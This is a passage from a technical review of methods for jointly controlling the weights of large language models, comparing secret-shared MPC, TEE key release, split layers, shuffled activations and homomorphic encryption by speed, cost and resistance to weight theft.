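Some of the largest reductions in traffic come from replacing the steps that need the most communication with simpler functions. In tests by Dong and colleagues on a matrix of 128 by 1,024 numbers, MPCFormer's quadratic substitute for GELU needed 2.3 MB of traffic, compared with 54.5 MB for PUMA's close approximation. For softmax, the figures were 3.4 MB and 35 MB. With MPCFormer's substitutes, the developer has to retrain the model.

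*MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) changes the model's architecture during fine-tuning so that less of the work runs under MPC. The resulting models run 2.4 to 11.3 times as fast as ordinary fine-tuned models and typically keep over 90% of their performance. If the largest gain carried over to PUMA's projected 27 minutes per token, a 500-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 20 hours instead of nine days. However, losing several percent of its performance could erase much of the lead that made the model worth protecting.

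The method also starts from an open model, so only the changes from fine-tuning are secret. A developer who also needs to keep the original weights secret might not get the same savings.

FLUTE, a two-party system from 2026, ran a 70-billion-parameter model by encrypting only part of the Transformer. Das, Azad and Saxena leave it out of their size record because its guarantee is weaker than that of systems that protect everything. Partial encryption can be sensible if the exposed part reveals little about a user's prompt, but it would be a serious weakness for joint custody, because any party that ran some layers unencrypted would have a copy of them. That party could also train a replacement for the protected part using the values entering and leaving it. FLUTE's result therefore doesn't show that parties can run a fully shared model of that size.

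Other systems gain speed by letting a party see activations in shuffled order, so that it can compute softmax or GELU directly instead of through a slow protocol. The title of the 2024 paper on PermLLM, one such system, claims inference "within 3 seconds" over a wide-area network. But Das, Azad and Saxena report that attackers have since recovered weights from systems that rely on shuffling. Sharing the weights is meant to keep them secret, so such a leak defeats its purpose even if prompts stay hidden.

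These trade-offs are common. The review attributes the main gain in 17 of its 62 papers to a change in the model or the task, and in five to a weaker security assumption. For joint custody, changing the model is safer than weakening the security assumption, because the parties can measure how much ability the model has lost before they rely on it. They may not discover that a weaker assumption is inadequate until someone finds an attack.

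### Training and fine-tuning on shares

Training is much harder than inference because it adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight affected the error, and a weight update. The 2025 preprint of *SecP-Tuning* reports a test of ordinary fine-tuning under two-party MPC on RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters. One training step on a 512-token text took about ten minutes, with 73% of that time spent on the backward pass and the update. Softmax, which appears in both the forward and backward passes, accounted for 75% of the time.

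The preprint also reports 970 GB of traffic per step over a 3-gigabit-per-second link. These figures can't both be right if the step took ten minutes, since the link can carry only 225 GB in each direction in that time. A total of 970 gigabits, or about 121 GB, would fit within that limit.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SecP-Tuning*, avoid the backward pass by leaving the weights alone. They train a "soft prompt", a short list of vectors placed before the user's text that steers the model's answers. Each step works as follows:

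- The data owner adds a trial prompt to its text and splits the combined vectors into two shares.
- The two parties run the model forward on shares of both the weights and the text, and the data owner gets the result.
- The data owner calculates the error on its own computer, without encryption, and uses it to choose the next trial prompts.

The data owner chooses the numbers in the prompt with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries many variations and moves towards those with the smallest errors. CMA-ES works badly when adjusting thousands of numbers at once, so it adjusts a much shorter list, which a fixed random matrix expands into the full prompt.

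Luo and colleagues also replace softmax. Ordinary attention computes an exponential for every pair of tokens. Their version converts each query and key into a list of random cosine features, and the dot product of two lists approximates the exponential. The parties can then combine all the keys and values once and reuse the result for every query, so the work grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square.

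Together, these changes made tuning about 12 times as fast as full fine-tuning and cut traffic by a factor of about 17. Tuning was also 16 times as fast as training a soft prompt by the usual gradient method, and used a twentieth of the traffic. On five tasks with few training examples, it performed about as well as the gradient-based methods.

This lets an organisation adapt a shared model to private data, but the joint owners can't use it to change the model's weights. If they wanted to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, a soft prompt would be fragile, because they could later agree to run the model without it, or a thief with the weights could leave it out. Changing the weights would require full fine-tuning. At ten minutes per step, 1,000 steps would take about a week even for RoBERTa-large, which is about one-twentieth the size of LLaMA-7B.

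Training a language model from scratch on shares is far from feasible. Meta trained LLaMA-7B on about a trillion tokens. At 512 tokens every ten minutes, RoBERTa-large running on shares would take about 37,000 years to process that much text. For the foreseeable future, someone will have to train the model normally and split the weights afterwards.

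## Cheaper ways to share control, and what they give up

In published tests, a 7-billion-parameter model running on secret-shared weights takes minutes to generate each token. Organisations that want joint control of a large model soon must therefore consider faster methods that protect the weights less well. They could secret-share only a decryption key, give each party a readable piece of the model, let a party see activations in scrambled order, or compute on encrypted weights. These methods differ in who can copy the weights, who can stop the model, how much it costs to run, and whom or what the parties must trust.

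### Sharing only the key

The method with the least overhead is to encrypt the weights once and secret-share the key. On its own, this protects the weights only until the parties decrypt them, because whoever controls the machine can then copy them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces this risk by using hardware to isolate a program, so that the machine's operating system and other software can't read or change the program's memory. As Duddu and He explain, a TEE also offers remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check which program is running inside.

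With a TEE, the parties can release the key in these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, gives the encrypted file to the organisation that will host the model, and gives each party a share of the key.
2. The host starts an agreed program in the TEE. The program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one inside.
3. Each party sends the TEE a fresh random number. The TEE returns a statement that contains this number, a hash of the program and the program's public key. It signs the statement with a key that the hardware protects.
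4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. If it agrees to the release, it encrypts its share with the program's public key and sends it.
5. Once t + 1 shares have arrived, the program rebuilds the decryption key in protected memory, decrypts the weights and begins to answer queries.

The random number stops the host from reusing an old statement. The hash reveals any change to the program, such as an extra line that saves the weights to disk. The statement must include the public key because the host could otherwise show the parties a genuine statement, give them its own public key, and read the shares they sent.

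These messages come to a few kilobytes however large the model is, and the parties don't have to exchange anything more while it runs. They can still keep some control by having the program erase the weights after, say, 10,000 answers unless t + 1 parties approve more. The host couldn't reset the count by restarting the program, because a restarted program would need the key again. The program could also require signatures from t + 1 parties for every query, which would add one round trip to each answer. This is close to the consent to every pass that Martic and colleagues wanted, and it runs at almost ordinary speed, but it depends on the hardware and on the program being correct. The host can always stop the model by switching off the machine.

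Sharing the key doesn't change which coalitions can rebuild the model, since t + 1 parties can pool their key shares and decrypt any copy of the file. Once the parties have released the key, someone who breaks into the TEE can also get the weights, without any shares. Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the hardware manufacturer, and they leave out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing.

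### The speed and security of the hardware

Language models normally run on GPUs, and most TEEs are part of a CPU. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 3 and 4 billion parameters in Intel's TDX, a CPU-based TEE. Running everything inside the TEE took almost twice as long as sending the matrix products to an ordinary GPU on the same machine. The faster arrangement hides the user's prompt by adding noise to the activations before they go to the GPU and removing its effect afterwards. The GPU still needs the actual weights to compute the products, so whoever runs it would get the shared model.

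Batan Arachchige and colleagues also review systems that try to hide weights from the GPU. SOTER multiplies the parameters of an operation by a random number before sending them to the GPU. If a single number scales a whole matrix, the ratios between its weights stay visible. TwinShield protects some steps by scaling and reordering values, a method Batan Arachchige and colleagues call ad hoc and open to algebraic attack.

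A TEE that includes the GPU avoids these problems. Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured one on Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found that it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7% and barely slowed large models or long texts. The delay came mainly from moving data between the CPU and the GPU.

Researchers agree less about how secure these GPUs are. Duddu and He consider them ready for large models and note that the main cloud companies offer them. Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that Nvidia has published few specifications, which makes independent analysis difficult. They also cite reports that the GPUs' memory is unencrypted, whereas CPU-based TEEs encrypt theirs to resist attacks on the hardware.

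Encrypted memory hasn't stopped physical attacks on CPU-based TEEs either. In 2025, university researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used a device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000. Together, the attacks defeated TEEs from Intel and AMD, and the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys that sign attestation statements. A host with such a key can produce a valid statement for a program running outside a TEE, and the parties would then send their key shares to a machine that could save the weights. The TEE.fail researchers showed that the extracted keys also undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on a CPU-based TEE. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks.

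Parties can reduce the danger by accepting statements only from particular chips they have inspected, and by having guards or cameras from several organisations watch the machines. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both anti-tamper hardware and shared model governance as unsolved. Key release is therefore a reasonable defence against remote hackers and most employees, but a poor one against the host, which has the machine. This is a serious weakness for Forethought's proposal, which aims to protect a model from a government that might seize the data centre.

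### Splitting the model into readable pieces

Another low-overhead method is to give each party some of the model's layers, unencrypted. The first party runs its layers and sends the activations to the next, which continues from there. Each pass needs only one message between each pair of neighbouring parties, and the arithmetic is the same as usual.

*Cascadia* (2026) divides the layers of Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, among eleven personal computers. Working on 88 texts at once, the computers produced about 60 tokens per second in total, or one token every 1.5 seconds for each text. PUMA is projected to take 2.6 hours per token for a model less than half that size. *Cascadia* aimed to run a large model on inexpensive machines, so it didn't test whether the pieces would be safe with eleven different owners. Each owner would have the real weights of about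 an eleventh of the model, and ten owners together would have all but one piece.

Martic and colleagues asked in 2018 whether that missing piece would protect the model. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob the rest. To train the model, Alice sends activations to Bob, who finishes the forward pass, calculates the error and sends back the gradients she needs to adjust her layer. Neither can train or run the model alone unless they can replace the part the other holds. Martic and colleagues called replacing the missing part the model completion problem and measured how much training it takes. They assumed that the attacker has every weight except the missing ones, along with all the training data or, for a game-playing model, a simulator.

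Their measure, called MC-hardness, compares the cost of retraining with the cost of the original training:

MC-hardness(α) = expected steps to reach level α by retraining ÷ expected steps to reach it originally,

using the fastest retraining method available. (The exact definition takes the expected value of the ratio.) The level α is the fraction of the original improvement that the attacker recovers. Suppose training reduced a model's error from 100% to 40%. At α = 0.8, the target is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100% = 52%. If the original training reached 52% after 10,000 steps and retraining gets there in 2,000, the hardness is 0.2. It can't exceed 1, because the attacker could ignore the pieces and train from scratch.

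Martic and colleagues trained several models, reset one layer to random values and retrained. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also tested three agents that learn by trial and error: A3C and Rainbow on Atari games, and IMPALA on DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game levels. The table gives the median amount of training needed when they retrained all the weights, as a percentage of the amount originally needed to reach the same performance. Each range covers the different layers they reset.

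| Model | Task | Full performance | Half the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 39–44% | 6–18% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34–36% | 2–9% |
| A3C | 44 Atari games | 11–92% | 7–100% |
| Rainbow, with the trained agent's experience | 54 Atari games | 39–52% | 25–34% |
| Rainbow, without that experience | 54 Atari games | 70–71% | 49–58% |
| IMPALA | 28 DeepMind Lab levels | 39–51% | 28–62% |

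The agents were generally harder to complete because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and has to explore the game again. Rainbow recovered much faster when it could learn from a record of the original agent's play, so parties who split such a model would also have to protect that record.

The number of missing weights had little effect on how much training it took to replace them. A3C's first layer has 8,192 weights, less than 1% of the total, but replacing it took 92% of the original training, or 66% if the other layers stayed fixed. A later layer with 1.18 million weights took 33%. Dividing the weights equally therefore doesn't give the parties equal power.

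Martic and colleagues reported that full recovery took about 40% as much training as the original in many settings. For the image classifiers, that figure may reflect the training schedule more than the difficulty of recovery. Training normally ends with smaller adjustments, which bring the last gains in accuracy. ResNet50's original training lasted 60,000 batches of images, and the retraining switched to its smallest adjustments after 20,000. If the best results came only after that switch, recovery could hardly have taken less than a third of the original training, and it took 34–36% whichever layer was missing. Recovery might have taken less training on a shorter schedule. Martic and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds and expect that much faster methods exist.

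An attacker who accepts a slightly worse model can save much more. For ResNet50, the better of two retraining methods recovered 90% of the improvement with 2–15% of the training originally needed to reach that level. ResNet50 is a residual network, which adds each block's output to the block's input instead of replacing the input. Transformers do the same, so language models may also be relatively easy to complete. Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing up to half the layers of some open language models, then retraining them a little, reduced their accuracy on question-answering tests only slightly.

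If the 40% figure did apply to GPT-4, completing the model would cost about $31 million, based on an estimated training cost of $78 million. That would deter most thieves, but not a government or a large competitor. In ordinary use, the parties would also see activations, which the attacker in the experiments wasn't allowed to exploit. A party that knows what went into the missing layers and what came out can train a replacement to imitate them.

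*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2025) makes pieces of a model stolen at different times hard to combine. Suppose one party's layer outputs 6 and the next party multiplies it by a weight of 5 to get 30. If the first party doubles the weights that produce its output and the second halves its weight, the result is still 12 × 2.5 = 30. A thief who took the first party's piece before this change and the second party's piece after it would get 6 × 2.5 = 15. The actual method multiplies whole vectors by random matrices, and the next party's weights undo the change. Like refreshing shares, this helps against theft spread over time, but parties that combine their current pieces still get a working model.

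### Showing a party scrambled activations

Some systems keep the weights secret but let one party see activations, so that it can compute the nonlinear steps directly. Usually, a server holds the weights and the client sees the activations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, cite estimates that the nonlinear steps take 75–90% of the time in fully encrypted systems. If the client computes them in the clear, each takes only two rounds of communication, however complicated the function is. Li, Wang and colleagues report that this makes systems tens of times as fast. Removing 75–90% of the running time would by itself make them only 4 to 10 times as fast, so part of that gain must come from other differences between the systems.

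If the client saw the activations in their original order, it could work out the weights from what enters and leaves each matrix. To prevent this, the server shuffles the values before revealing them. GELU treats every value separately, so the client can apply it in any order and the parties can restore the order afterwards. Softmax and normalisation combine the values in a row, but shuffling the row only shuffles their results in the same way. A client guessing the order of 100 values would face about 10¹⁵⁷ possibilities.

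*PermLLM* (2024) combines this method with secret sharing and generates a token every 3 seconds with ChatGLM-6B, which has about 6 billion parameters. This is around 50 times as fast as PUMA's test with a model of similar size, though the conditions differed. *PermLLM* describes the loss of privacy as negligible but lists its non-standard security assumption as its main limitation.

STIP, a 2023 protocol, also relies on reordering values. The developer rearranges the rows and columns of the weight matrices and gives the result to a server. The rearranged model computes the same function as the original as long as the order is consistent from one layer to the next. The protocol is fast because the server does ordinary arithmetic, but it gives the server every number in those matrices.

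Li and colleagues showed that a client can recover weights despite the scrambling. They tested their attack on Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, and GPT-2. The attack matched the values from different queries with mean squared errors of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, and in most cases the recovered weights differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² in L1 norm. The attack needed about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and 49,000 for GPT-2. Li and colleagues estimated that it would cost around one dollar at the prices of a commercial language-model service. The attacker followed the protocol throughout, so checks against malicious parties wouldn't have detected the attack.

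The stolen models performed worse at first, but a few minutes of further training restored nearly all of the lost performance. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2's perplexity (lower is better) rose from 21.11 to 47.92 with the recovered weights, then fell to 21.15 after at most six minutes of training. Pythia-70m's rose from 31.81 to 44.46, then fell to 32.43.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow, and they tested nothing near the size of ChatGLM-6B. Size is still a weak defence, because the number of queries grows only in proportion to the widest matrix dimension, not the number of weights. Recovering Llama 2 70B's weights would take about 460,000 queries by their rule of 16 per unit of width. It is an open question whether those weights would be accurate enough to use, but a developer would take a large risk by assuming they wouldn't be.

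The damage would be greater under joint custody. If the parties held the weights in shares but let one of them see scrambled activations, that party might recover the whole model without colluding with the others.

*Cascade*, by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, instead hides the user's text by dividing its tokens among several parties. They report that their system is orders of magnitude faster than MPC and resists an attack that works well against other schemes that lack cryptographic guarantees. However, a party that runs tokens through a layer needs that layer's weights, so *Cascade* protects the text but provides no joint custody of the model.

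### Homomorphic encryption with a shared key

A developer could give the parties joint control with very little communication by encrypting the weights homomorphically and splitting the decryption key among the parties, as Martic and colleagues described in 2018. A server runs the model on the encrypted weights and the client's encrypted prompt. Each party then uses its share of the key to partially decrypt the result, and the client combines these partial decryptions into the answer without anyone having to rebuild the key.

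Since the client needs each token before it can ask for the next, the parties would have to consent to every token. They could also give each party a veto, because partial decryption doesn't require the 2t + 1 parties that multiplying Shamir shares does. Placing the parties on different continents might add a quarter of a second per token, instead of the minutes that MPC would spend waiting for messages.

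Any t + 1 parties can together decrypt the weights as well as the answers, so security still depends on no t + 1 of them colluding. The parties must also know what they are decrypting, because a dishonest server could submit encrypted weights in place of an answer, and the parties couldn't tell the two apart while they are encrypted. In the usual format, each encrypted message holds 32,768 numbers, so a server and a client working together could extract 8 billion weights in about 244,000 decryptions. To prevent this, the parties would have to repeat the server's computation or require a proof that it was correct.

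Current systems for language models don't work this way, because they were built to hide the prompt. In *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the server's weights and biases are unencrypted, so the server can multiply encrypted columns of activations by ordinary numbers and add them up. This avoids rotations, which are slow operations that move values around inside an encrypted message. For joint custody, the server would have to multiply encrypted activations by encrypted weights.

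Encrypting the weights would also make them much larger. With MOAI's settings, one encrypted message takes up to 28.6 MB, or about 870 bytes per weight when the message is filled with weights. An 8-billion-parameter model could therefore grow from 16 GB to about 7 TB. The server could reduce this by using a smaller format for weights in steps that need to support less further calculation.

Even with unencrypted weights, homomorphic inference is slow. Zhang and colleagues took about ten hours to run BERT-base on a batch of 256 inputs using an Nvidia H200 GPU, an average of 2.36 minutes per input. Bootstrapping, the noise-removal step, took about three quarters of the time. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on three language tests.

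Several groups have now reached 8 billion parameters:

- *Cerium* (2025) processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B and produced the first token in 241 seconds on one Nvidia B200 GPU and 43 seconds on eight. The unencrypted model took 0.02 seconds on one GPU. The encrypted run needed 5,890 bootstrapping operations.
- *Cachemir* (2026) adds a KV cache to encrypted inference. It tested parts of Llama-3-8B on an A100 GPU and used their times to estimate the total.
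- Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran all 32 layers in sequence on a single H100 with a 128-token input. They believe theirs is the first open-source system to run Llama 3 from start to finish with this type of encryption on a GPU.

Timing complete runs matters because adding up separately timed steps can leave work out. Zhang and colleagues say that the published times for NEXUS, an earlier homomorphic system, are only such sums and omit the time needed to convert data between the formats its steps use. They also found that its normalisation method can't handle the range of values in BERT-base. The published times are therefore probably too low.

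*Cerium*'s 43 seconds on eight GPUs is still more than 2,000 times the unencrypted time on one GPU, but it compares well with MPC between distant parties. If a 32-layer model needed the 38 round trips per layer measured for BERT with function secret sharing, parties with a 70-millisecond round-trip time would spend 85 seconds per token just waiting for messages. Homomorphic encryption could lose that advantage if the weights were encrypted too, and no published test of a model this large has measured how much slower that would be.

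### The methods side by side

The table treats homomorphic encryption twice, because existing systems leave the weights with the server.

| Method | Who can copy the weights | Who can stop the model | Cost | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key, released to a TEE | Any t + 1 key holders with the encrypted file; anyone who breaks the TEE after release | The host; any n − t key holders, if the program requires renewed approval | Less than 7% extra time for most queries on an H100 | The chip manufacturer, the program and the physical security of the machine |
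| Readable pieces | Each party has its own piece; a large group can retrain what it lacks | Any party, until the others replace its piece | Close to ordinary inference | That replacing a missing piece is too expensive |
| Weights in shares, scrambled activations visible | Any t + 1 parties; possibly one party that sees the activations | Any party the protocol needs, until someone recovers the weights | About 3 seconds per token at 6 billion parameters | That scrambling hides enough, which is false for small models |
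| Homomorphic encryption, as tested | The server already has them | The server | 43 seconds to the first token at 8 billion parameters, on eight GPUs | The server |
| Homomorphic encryption, encrypted weights and shared key | Any t + 1 key holders | The server; any n − t key holders | Higher than with unencrypted weights; unmeasured at 8 billion parameters | The encryption, non-collusion and a check on what the parties decrypt |
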